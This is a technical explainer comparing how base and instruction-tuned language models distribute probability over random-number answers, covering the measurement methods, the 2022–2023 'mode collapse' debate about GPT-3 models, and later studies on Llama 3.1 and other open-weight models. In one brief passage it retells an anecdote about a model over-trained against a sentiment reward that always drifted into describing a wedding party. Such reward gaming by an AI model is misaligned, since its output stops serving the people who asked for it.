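# Base and instruction-tuned language models asked for random answers: how their probabilities differ

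## What a language model does when asked for a random answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model writes longer replies by repeating this step. When a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, the model assigns some probability to each of the ten numbers, and to everything else it could write, before it writes an answer. To follow the request faithfully, it would give each number a probability of one tenth.

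How closely a model matches the odds a prompt asks for depends a good deal on its training. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then train it further to follow requests, which makes it a *tuned model*, the kind people use in chat products. Researchers who have compared the two since 2022 have mostly found that base models come closer to the requested odds, while tuned models put most of their probability on one or a few answers.

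People use chatbots to break ties or replace a coin flip, as Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. Some social scientists also use language models in place of survey respondents, counting each call as one draw from a population's opinions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that calls to tuned models are not such draws, because the same simulated person tends to give the same answer every time.

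### From prompt to number

For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1. For a token with logit $u_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the prompt "So long and thanks for". The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns them into the next-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

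Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Two tokens are equally likely, as in a fair coin flip, when their logits are equal, and a 70/30 choice requires the first token's logit to be higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

The same weights and prompt give the same logits every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Any randomness comes from the sampler, ordinary code that picks one token from the distribution. Under greedy decoding it picks the most probable token, so the toy model would write "all" on every run. Under random sampling it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains the number. If "all" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.44 and "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, a draw of 0.60 produces "the". The sampler adds the token to the text, the network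 computes a new distribution for the next position, and the process repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Two common settings change the distribution just before the draw. Temperature divides all logits by a chosen number, and nucleus truncation (top-p) keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Jang and colleagues emphasise that the sampler provides the randomness, so the network itself can be deterministic. The network has to supply the right probabilities. If it gives "3" a probability of 0.94, a sampler with a perfect random number generator will still return 3 in about 94 calls out of 100.

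Separate calls share no memory, so one call cannot correct for another, and a thousand calls will give an even spread of answers only if the probabilities within each call are even. When the user asks for many numbers in a single reply, however, the model conditions on the numbers it has already written, and a tendency to avoid repeats can make the list look balanced. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 15 probability distributions, tests the two arrangements separately for this reason.

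### Base models and tuned models

Base and tuned models respond differently to almost any prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which was tuned from the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

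Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. On average, that penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows in the training text. A base model that continues a request for a random number is therefore predicting which number a text of this sort would contain. Its answers need not be evenly spread, because people favour some numbers when they write down "random" ones. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that 7 was the most frequent answer from the base models they sampled, though by a much smaller margin than after tuning.

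Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, usually has three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues next-token training on requests paired with well-made responses, which the model learns to imitate.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts probability towards the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs both.
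- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model generate its own responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well. In one widely used algorithm, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes, the model writes a group of responses to each question and the training compares each response's score with the rest of the group.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two openly documented recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Both run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the answer. Other developers skip stages. Jang and colleagues report that Mistral's public description of its 7B model, version 0.3, mentions SFT but not RLHF.

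Terminology varies. Jurafsky and Martin use "instruction tuning" only for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, West and Potts refer to "aligned" models, and most other researchers call the final model "instruction-tuned" regardless of which training stages it went through. The last usage is convenient for comparisons with a base model.

A base model does not reliably follow a bare request, so researchers often give it a few-shot prompt, which shows some worked questions and answers before the real question. Jang and colleagues show their base models three such examples and send the tuned versions the plain request in chat format. This separates a failure to follow the instruction from a failure to match the odds. But the two versions then answer different prompts, which could explain part of any gap between them.

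### Three things to measure

The measurement that takes the least compute is the probability of the first token, because one pass through the network gives the whole next-token distribution after the prompt, with no sampling error. This can be enough for one-word answers. In their rock-paper-scissors experiments, West and Potts calculated the probability of each move by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for it.

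A chat model may not begin its reply with the answer. Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small tuned model from Alibaba, for a random integer and told it to reply with only the number. With its reasoning mode off, the most probable first token was "Sure", at 0.407, followed by "Let" at 0.192 and "I" at 0.071. With reasoning on, a marker that opens a block of reasoning had a probability of 0.99965, leaving almost none for any digit. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in multiple-choice surveys in *My Answer is C*. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the option with the most probable first token differed from the option in the written reply in up to 66% of cases, partly because the model often refused to answer. For the largest version, the mismatch was as low as 13%. Those models date from 2023 and the percentages are out of date, but the Qwen3 result shows that some chat models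 still begin with a preamble.

Researchers can avoid a preamble with a prefill, a fixed opening such as "Answer: " that they place at the start of the model's reply so that the answer has to come next. The model may still keep writing after the answer. When Ansari prefilled the tuned Mistral 7B's reply and asked for a number from 1 to 5, the token "3" had a probability of 0.797, but the model almost never stopped after the digit, and the probability of a complete bare answer was below 0.00005. With longer ranges, the first token can also be ambiguous, since "1" may be the whole answer or the start of 17.

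The *answer distribution* deals with this by assigning probabilities to complete answers. To get the probability of "17", a researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens in order, then multiplies by the probability that the reply ends there. The researcher adds up the results for the different ways of writing 17, because in most vocabularies "17" with and without a leading space are different tokens with very different probabilities. Without the stopping step, the probability of "1" would include replies that continue with "7". The sum over all allowed answers is the *valid mass*, the probability that the model gives an allowed answer and nothing else.

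This method misses any answer outside the list of spellings. A reply such as "Sure, how about 17?" counts as invalid, though most users would accept the 17. The method also needs the model's logits, which in practice mostly limits it to models with downloadable weights. For GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues could read only the 20 most probable tokens through OpenAI's interface, too few to cover a choice from 1 to 100. Even an exact result applies to only one wording of the prompt.

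Most studies call the model many times and count the replies. This works for any model and captures every kind of reply, including preambles and refusals. West and Potts sampled until they had 1,500 valid answers from each model, and Jang and colleagues made 200 calls per condition. Counts are noisy, though. A perfect generator, asked 100 times for a number from 1 to 100, would miss about 37 of the numbers by chance. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* criticises an earlier study for relying on samples of 100. Counts also combine the model's own probabilities with the effects of the sampler's settings. Researchers usually discard replies they cannot parse, which is harmless when such replies are few, as in West and Potts's data, but misleading when they make up most of the output.

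### Distance, entropy and valid mass

The usual yardstick for a mismatch is the total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Total variation distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The maximum distance from an even spread over N answers is 1 − 1/N, or 0.80 for five answers, because even a model that always gives the same answer overlaps with the even spread by 1/N.

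Entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, measures how spread out the probabilities are without comparing them to a target. In nats, it runs from 0 for a fixed answer to ln N when all N answers are equally likely. For an even target, the shortfall from ln N (the entropy deficit) gives much the same information as TV. For other targets, entropy can mislead. If a model is asked for a 70/30 choice and gives 30/70, its entropy matches the target's exactly, but its TV is 0.40.

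Take a request for a random integer from 1 to 5 and two invented models that always give a valid answer.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | TV | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested distribution | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Mild preference | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| Near-fixed answer | 0 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, the differences from 0.20 are 0.05, 0, 0.10, 0 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20. Half of that gives a TV of 0.10. In the bottom row, they are 0.20, 0.18, 0.74, 0.16 and 0.20, which add up to 1.48 and give a TV of 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.80. The bottom row is close to what Jang and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4o for a uniform choice from 1 to 5. It returned the same number in 94.3% of 200 calls, a TV of 0.743. Noise explains very little of this, since 200 draws from a perfect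 generator would typically give a TV of about 0.06.

Both invented models have the same modal answer, 3, so under greedy decoding each would return 3 every time. Over 1,000 sampled calls, the first would return 3 about 300 times and the second about 940 times, and the second would never return 1 or 5. Real models differ as widely. Among the tuned models that Ansari prefilled and asked for a number from 1 to 30, SmolLM2-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B both favoured 17. SmolLM2 gave it a probability of 0.07, about twice the uniform probability, and had a TV of 0.26. Gemma gave it 0.9996 and had a TV of 0.966. A list of models' favourite numbers, which is how this subject often reaches the public, would show the same result for both.

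A low TV means little without the valid mass. In Ansari's measurements for that range, the base Mistral 7B came closest to uniform, with a TV of 0.061. Its valid mass was 0.027, so that TV describes only the 2.7% of cases in which the model wrote a bare number and stopped. Ansari excluded every condition with a valid mass below 0.10 from the main comparison.

By comparing base and tuned models on these measures, we can calculate whether tuning moves the probabilities away from the distribution requested in the prompt, how far it moves them, and whether any sampler setting can bring them back.

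## GPT-3 and its tuned versions, 2022 to 2023: a first report and a challenge to it

One of the earliest comparisons of base and tuned models on random numbers came from a user of OpenAI's paid interface. In 2022 OpenAI offered two GPT-3 models there, the original base model davinci and a newer model tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002. Users could send the same prompt to both and see the probability of each token in the reply, along with a short list of the most likely alternatives.

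In September 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described a finding by janus, a pseudonymous user who worked at the AI alignment startup Conjecture, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. When asked for a random number, the older GPT-3 gave a different reply each time, and some replies didn't answer the request. The tuned model almost always answered 63, and most of its other answers were 66. Rewording the request changed which number it preferred. Both models ran at the same temperature, so Alexander attributed the difference to training. The tuned model gave 63 a probability of 36% but returned it more often than that, which a temperature below 1 or luck in a short run could explain.

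### The number 97

Janus published a fuller account, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, on 8 November 2022. "Mode collapse" is a term from image generation for a network that ends up producing only a few kinds of picture. Janus used it for any strong tendency to give particular replies. Most of the post is about longer text. For example, when asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept writing that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. Random numbers were a cleaner test, because nobody at OpenAI would have deliberately rewarded one particular number.

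The main prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and then began the answer with "Ok, the integer is", so the number had to come next, as with a prefill. Ian McKenzie, who worked with janus on a related project, plotted the probability each model gave to every number from 0 to 100. The base model, davinci, had a fairly even distribution with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model had a much stronger preference for 97.

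Janus also varied the prompt. Small changes usually left the tuned model's top choice the same but could reorder the rest. Entirely different prompts often changed the top choice, usually to 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. A uniform distribution over 101 integers gives each about 1%, so the total variation distance from uniform was at least 0.09 when the top choice had a probability of 10%, and at least 0.69 when it had 70%. The base model still gave 42 a mildly higher probability with almost every prompt. The two models' rankings of the numbers looked unrelated, except that 42 was often near the top in both.

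Janus saw a possible flaw in this test, which is that the prompt does not specify where the number came from. A model that predicts people's own picks should give uneven probabilities. Janus therefore wrote prompts in which someone rolls a fair die and reports the result. The tuned model still favoured the highest number. A commenter who repeated the six-sided version found that text-davinci-002 gave "6" a probability above 73%, compared with 17% for a fair die.

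text-davinci-002 did give a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's, when the prompt looked like a Python interpreter session. Much of that improvement disappeared when janus put the same code inside a chat.

### The correction about training

The post's original title was *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. Eleven days after posting it, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Janus shortened the original title, left the body unchanged, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF".

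The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF, and its documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. OpenAI mentioned in a side note to a blog post that it had trained the models it offered on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different training method". In new documentation in late November, it called this method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released after janus's post, had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model.

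The preference for 97 was therefore evidence about supervised fine-tuning, but it did not entirely rule out an influence from RLHF. In the discussion of the *Update*, one commenter relayed Jan Leike of OpenAI's answer that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the preference by imitating them. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not published the training data.

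*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a safety paper from February 2023, still linked mode collapse to RLHF after the correction. It calls mode collapse a "pretty well-understood" difference between pretrained models and models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and cites janus.

### The 2023 reply

On 20 March 2023 a team at Conjecture, janus's own company, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The title means that RLHF did not seem to cause more mode collapse than other kinds of fine-tuning. The team added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and compared it with text-davinci-002 and a base model on five prompts, two of them from janus.

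| Prompt | Range | Text just before the number |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, from janus | 0 to 100 | "Ok, the integer is" |
| Conversation with a friendly AI assistant, from janus | 0 to 100 | "The integer I am thinking of is" |
| Request for a number "uniformly at random" | 1 to 100 | "Sure, here's the number:" |
| Python session that calls a random integer function | 1 to 100 | "A random integer is" |
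| Shell command that draws a random number | 1 to 100 | "random number:" |

On janus's question-and-answer prompt, text-davinci-003 did not concentrate its probability on 97. A commenter on the original post had already asked the new model for its favourite number and found its probabilities much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. The 2023 post's measurements agreed with janus's for text-davinci-002, which concentrated its probability in response to both of janus's prompts.

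The team then compared the entropy of the models' next-token distributions on janus's two prompts and the two code sessions. The base model did not always have the highest entropy, as it would if tuning always concentrated probability. On the "uniformly at random" request, it had the lowest entropy of the three. The team later called that result weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer the request with a number from 0 to 100, so its entropy there mostly measured the spread of its probability over other tokens.

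The team also suggested that RLHF might do less damage than supervised fine-tuning because it usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. They conceded that the mathematical bound behind this argument might be too loose to matter, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which came out after they had written the post, showed an RLHF model with lower entropy than its base. In the end, they thought the effect was less clear-cut than the forum believed, and they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more of it than supervised fine-tuning.

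### Which model was the base?

Both posts at first used davinci as the base model. Readers of the 2023 post pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, which had more pretraining. Comparing them with davinci therefore mixes the effects of tuning and extra pretraining.

The error does little to weaken janus's result. In a footnote, janus had named code-davinci-002 as the more likely base for text-davinci-002 and reported that code-davinci-002's random-number predictions were typically very similar to davinci's and unrelated to text-davinci-002's. This comparison serves as a control for the extra pretraining, which left the preferences among numbers nearly unchanged, while a comparatively small amount of tuning changed them a great deal.

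The 2023 post's most striking evidence against janus was a case in which the base model, davinci, had by far the lowest entropy. The team replaced davinci with code-davinci-002 and reported that most of their observations held. There was still no consistent order among the models, but no case as stark remained.

### What the interface left out

OpenAI's interface showed only part of each next-token distribution. According to the *Completions* reference page, it returns at most the five most likely tokens at each position, plus the sampled token if it is not among them.

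The top-five limit hides more of a flat distribution than of a concentrated one. If a model spread its probability evenly over 101 numbers, the top five would cover about 5% of the total. If it gave the number 97 a probability of 70%, they would cover at least 70%. The base model's distribution, whose flatness was in dispute, was therefore harder to measure.

The 2023 team had probabilities for the tokens from 0 to 100 but not for the rest of the vocabulary, so they drew error bars on the entropy. The upper end of each bar assumed that the remaining probability was spread evenly over all the other tokens. With 5% of the probability outside the numbers and 50,000 other tokens, the missing part adds 0.15 nats to the entropy if it all sits on one token and 0.69 nats if it is spread evenly. With 20% outside, the range is 0.32 to 2.49 nats. An even choice among 101 numbers has an entropy of 4.62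 nats, so a bar that wide can easily be larger than the difference between two models.

The problem is worst when a model rarely answers with a number. The commenter who repeated the die-roll prompt found that text-davinci-003 gave almost no probability to the digits 1 to 6 and a lot to placeholders such as "X" or a blank line to fill in. In such a case, the entropy of the whole next-token distribution is very weak evidence about the model's choice of number. Neither post separately reported the valid mass, which is the total probability of the valid answers.

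### Code and conversation

Two of the four prompts in the entropy comparison imitated computer sessions, which probably affected the outcome. In real logs of a Python session, a random number generator produces the number printed after a call to a random function, so a model that predicts such logs well should give a nearly flat distribution. When a person or an assistant is asked for a number, they choose it themselves, so an accurate prediction need not be flat.

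*Mysteries of mode collapse* had already reported that the effect was strongest in formats that resemble instruction data, such as questions and requests, and that the Python prompt avoided most of it. Two of the 2023 team's four prompts were Python and shell sessions, the kind of setting where janus had found that text-davinci-002 did well. A mixed ranking across all four prompts is compatible with the strong concentration the team saw in text-davinci-002 on the two conversational ones.

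The team thought a general effect of tuning should also appear outside chat formats, and they invited readers to find it there. They saw no collapse in early attempts to rewrite the code prompts as questions and answers. Janus, however, had found that putting the Python code in a chat brought back much of the bias. It is unclear from the two reports how much of the effect depends on the format alone, and a fair test would ask for the same range in each format.

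### Sameness in whole texts

The longest objection in the comments on the 2023 post was that the entropy of the next token can miss the kind of sameness that users notice. The commenter compared this to chess, where a grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win. A language model can likewise have many plausible next words and still end every story the same way.

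The commenter's example was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, that janus had retold. OpenAI had once trained a GPT model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever the prompt, its text eventually turned into a description of a wedding party. Entropy measured token by token might look normal until the wedding party appeared. In the commenter's experience with poetry, davinci was the most varied of the three OpenAI models and text-davinci-003 the least. The results for the number 97 had suggested the opposite order for the two tuned models.

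The commenter proposed measuring entropy over longer stretches, or comparing whole replies by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The 2023 post's writer replied that they had tried OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart. They added that they had not meant to call the mode collapse results wrong.

This objection is weaker for random integers. Each number from 0 to 100 was a single token, and the prompt already included the start of the answer, so the next-token distribution was nearly the same as the distribution over full answers. The objection matters more for the broader claim in the 2023 title, which five prompts asking for numbers could not establish.

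The team did test one longer text. Janus had asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story about a lawyer for Google's LaMDA chatbot, and the continuations kept ending with the narrator walking out. In the 2023 test, davinci produced the same ending in six of ten continuations, three others became repetitive, and one did neither. But the test again used davinci, and its temperature was 0.3, low enough to concentrate any model's output.

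Another commenter, replying to janus, attributed the concentration to tuning, saying that tuned models had learned to favour the most likely answer wherever possible, roughly as if training had scaled up all the logits.

### From OpenAI's interface to open weights

The exchange could not go much further with the same models. While the 2023 comments were still coming in, one reader noted that OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002, the base model needed for the comparison. The GPT-4 base model was apparently not going to be available either. OpenAI later replaced the original davinci with a different base model, davinci-002.

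Researchers turned to model families whose developers release both the base and tuned weights. With these models, the developer states which base each tuned model came from, researchers can read every token's probability, and a downloaded model stays available after its developer stops offering it. Researchers also began to treat the question as one about sampling in general. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023), Renda, Hopkins and Carbin evaluated language models as samplers in controlled settings, arguing that each reply may be good while the overall distribution of replies is not.

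In 2022, a commenter on janus's *Update* argued that settling the role of RLHF would require training several models with different methods on known data. Open weights alone do not reveal the training data, but where a developer also releases the intermediate versions, researchers can at least measure the model after each stage. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* set out to measure how much each step of a typical instruction-tuning or RLHF pipeline changes the diversity of a model's output.

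## Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions asked for a number from 0 to 10

In their 2025 paper, West and Potts compared two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 base model, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), with four tuned versions of each.

| Version | Developer | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Meta | None |
| Tulu-SFT | Allen Institute for AI | SFT |
| Tulu-DPO | Allen Institute for AI | SFT, then DPO |
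| Tulu-Full | Allen Institute for AI | SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| Llama-Instruct | Meta | SFT, rejection sampling and DPO |

In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to each request and the developer trains it further on the best ones. The three Tulu versions form a series because Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) started each training stage from the model the previous stage produced.

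The request was "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)." A model that followed it would give each of the eleven allowed answers a probability of about 9.1%. The word "uniformly" removes the ambiguity that janus had seen in the 2022 prompts, so an uneven spread does not follow the request even if it accurately imitates how people pick numbers.

Each tuned model received the request in its own chat format, and the base model received it as plain text. None of the prompts included worked examples. Tulu models tend to write an introductory phrase before the answer, so West and Potts sometimes prefilled the reply to make it easier to parse.

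### Reading the chi-square values

West and Potts measured the distance from an even spread with Pearson's chi-square statistic, which squares the gap between each number's count and its expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{x=0}^{10} \frac{(O_x - E)^2}{E}$$

Here $O_x$ is the number of times the model answered $x$, and $E$ is the expected count, about 136 (each model's 1,500 valid answers divided by the 11 possible numbers). A uniform random generator would have a chi-square of about 10 on average and would exceed 18.3 about one time in twenty.

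A model with ten times the chi-square is not ten times as far from uniform, because the statistic squares the gaps. The chi-square values below illustrate this with invented models that each give 7 a chosen probability and split the rest evenly among the other ten numbers. Sampling noise would add roughly 10 to each value.

| Probability of 7 | Expected count of 7 in 1,500 answers | Chi-square | TV from uniform |
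|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 136 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 225 | 63 | 0.06 |
| 28% | 420 | 649 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 750 | 3,038 | 0.41 |

From the second row to the third, chi-square rises about tenfold while the total variation distance roughly triples. Chi-square also grows in proportion to the number of answers, so its values are comparable only between models that gave the same number of answers.

### Single numbers

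Both base models were much closer to uniform than any of their tuned versions. The base models' chi-square values were still clearly higher than that of a control sample from Python's random number generator. The tuned models' values were roughly ten or more times as high as the base models'. If the unevenness had a similar shape in the base and tuned models, the tuned models were about three times as far from uniform in total variation distance.

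All the tuned versions favoured 7. Llama-Instruct was the most extreme and gave 7 in most of its answers, so its total variation distance from uniform was above 0.41 regardless of how often it gave each of the other ten numbers. Tulu-SFT was the least extreme. In 2023, the team at Conjecture suggested that RLHF might do less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but in this family the versions trained on preferences after supervised fine-tuning were further from uniform than the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

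At both sizes, the base model's most common answer was already 7, the same as the tuned models'. This is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, because 7 would come first in both base models only about once in 121 experiments if neither had any preference. Janus had seen little relation between the base and tuned models' rankings in GPT-3, but in Llama 3.1 tuning greatly strengthened a preference that was already there after pretraining.

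The preference for 7 probably comes from people. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a single digit, almost three times the share an even spread would give. The base models' histograms look close to flat, so their preference for 7 was probably weaker than the one in the surveys. Llama-Instruct's preference was much stronger than people's, so the model cannot simply be copying how often they choose 7.

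In all five versions, including the base, the 70B model was further from uniform than the 8B model. West and Potts call this surprising because larger models usually do better on standard tests, but they do not explain it. For the base models, the reason may be that a larger model predicts human text more accurately, including people's tendency to choose 7. The comparison is also imperfect because West and Potts ran the 8B models at full precision but stored the 70B models' weights as 8-bit numbers to fit them on four graphics cards.

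The tuned models' answers remained less uniform than the base model's even when West and Potts raised the temperature until their next-token entropy was at least as high. Less uniform choices are also a disadvantage in games where it helps to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the 70B base model lost 15 more rounds than it won in every 100, and the 70B Llama-Instruct lost 50 more than it won.

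### Lists of ten numbers

West and Potts then asked the same models for ten random numbers in one reply, still from 0 to 10. They discarded any list that was too short or contained anything other than integers in that range. The chi-square values below are calculated from all the numbers in the lists together.

| Version | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
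| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

Every model came closer to uniform than it had with single numbers. At 8B the base model was still much closer to uniform than the tuned ones, but at 70B all three Tulu versions had more even overall frequencies than the base. The tuned models were now more uniform at 70B than at 8B, while the base model's chi-square doubled.

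Avoiding repeats is enough to produce this evenness, because a list of ten different numbers uses all but one of the eleven available. Such a list is not random, because the first nine numbers leave only two possibilities for the tenth, whereas a fair generator could still return any of the eleven.

This severely limits the statistics. Even if a model left out the same number from every list, its overall frequencies would have a total variation distance of only 0.09 from uniform, while a model that gives single answers can reach 0.91. The chi-square can also be too low. A model that never repeated a number within a list and left one out at random would average about 1, compared with 10 for truly random draws.

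West and Potts checked for this by counting the repeats in each list. A fair generator that draws ten numbers from eleven most often produces three repeats, and produces none only about once in 650 tries. Three was also the most common count for the base model at both sizes, but zero was the most common for every tuned model. Among the tuned models, Tulu-SFT at 70B had repeat counts closest to the fair generator's.

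Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full also tended to put particular numbers in particular places in the list, while the base model and Tulu-SFT showed little such structure. This matters to anyone who asks for a list and uses only the first entry. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness when models were asked for 1,024 values at once. The overall frequencies for uniform targets were sometimes reasonably accurate, but the first and second values did not follow the requested distribution across repeated runs. The models also struggled to produce as many values as requested.

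Other researchers have since found a large gain from lists on different models and tasks:

- *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability would have to move along the number line to match the target. For uniform numbers it was about 0.01 when a model wrote all the numbers in one reply and about 0.15 when each came from a separate call.
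- Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o either for one answer per call or for a list of example answers in a single call. Averaged over five tasks with stated odds, the total variation distance was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for lists.

Asking for a list can therefore be a good way to get the right overall proportions, for example in a set of simulated survey answers. It works poorly when each number must be unpredictable from the earlier ones, and an even spread within a list does not show that the model would be equally likely to pick each number if asked for only one.

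### How far the result reaches

With 1,500 answers, chance typically moves the share of any one number by about 0.7 percentage points. That is negligible compared with the preference of a model that answers 7 most of the time, but it is large enough to blur the base models' ranking of the other ten numbers. The histograms are therefore better evidence of how concentrated the models' answers are than of their smaller preferences among the numbers.

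The models did not all receive the same prompt. West and Potts note that the wording may differ slightly for the base model, which often needs a request framed as part of a text rather than as a direct command. Llama-Instruct also received a system message describing it as an expert at following human instructions. These differences could explain some of the gap.

A later test of the 8B model suggests that prompt wording is not the main cause of the gap. Jang and colleagues asked the base model, with a few-shot prompt, and the tuned model, with a plain chat request, to choose uniformly from 1 to 5. The base model's total variation distance from uniform was 0.11, not far above what chance would produce, and the tuned model's was 0.45. The two prompts again differed from each other, but they also differed from those of West and Potts, and the gap was still large.

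West and Potts also suggest a possible trade-off between unpredictability and ordinary performance, because the models that scored higher on a public leaderboard tended to do worse on the paper's tasks. This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only ten models in one family. Tuning raises leaderboard scores and concentrates answers, so leaderboard scores and unpredictability would move in opposite directions across these models even if neither affected the other.

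All ten models descend from Llama 3.1, and the range from 0 to 10 contains the digit that people like best. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models from other developers concentrate their answers in the same way, or what tuned models choose when the range runs to 100. Ansari examined both questions in 2026 by calculating the probabilities directly, and found that the tuned model's probabilities were less uniform than its base model's in all 15 pairs that gave usable answers.

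## Fifteen model pairs measured exactly

Counting replies is a poor way to measure a distribution that is close to uniform. If a perfect generator returned 100 numbers from 1 to 30, chance alone would typically put the counts at a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.22 from uniform, and many base models are closer to uniform than that. Ansari instead calculated each model's answer distribution from its token probabilities. The study covers 18 open-weight models and five ranges, from 1 to 5 up to 1 to 100. Seventeen of the models have both a base and a tuned version, and 15 of those pairs gave usable answers in both.

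### From token probabilities to answers

Ansari scored two spellings of every integer, one with a leading space and one without, because the more probable one depends on how the prompt ends. A single pass of the network over the prompt and a spelling gives the probability of each token in that spelling. The product of these probabilities and the probability of stopping is the spelling's score, and the two scores add up to the probability of the integer:

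$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S_n} P(\text{stop} \mid x, s) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $S_n$ holds the two spellings of the integer $n$, and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the tokens of the spelling $s$. Dividing each $P(n)$ by the valid mass, which is the sum of $P(n)$ over all allowed integers, gives the probability of $n$ among the replies that consist of a bare, allowed number:

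$$P_{\text{cond}}(n) = \frac{P(n)}{\text{valid mass}}$$

Ansari's TV values compare this conditional distribution with an even spread.

The stop factor keeps answers such as "1" and "17" separate. In an invented model whose vocabulary has one token per digit, "17" is "1" followed by "7". The model begins its answer with "1" with probability 0.40. After "1", it stops with probability 0.05 and writes "7" with probability 0.60. After "17", it stops with probability 0.98.

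| Answer | Probability of the tokens | Probability of stopping | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 17 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.235 |

Without the stop factor, 1 would score 0.40 and 17 would score 0.24, although this model answers 17 about twelve times as often as 1. The 0.40 includes all replies that continue to 10, 12 or 17, so the scores for different answers would overlap and could add up to more than 1. If the spelling of 17 with a leading space contributed another 0.005, $P(17)$ would be 0.24. With a valid mass of 0.96, the conditional probability of 17 would then be 0.25.

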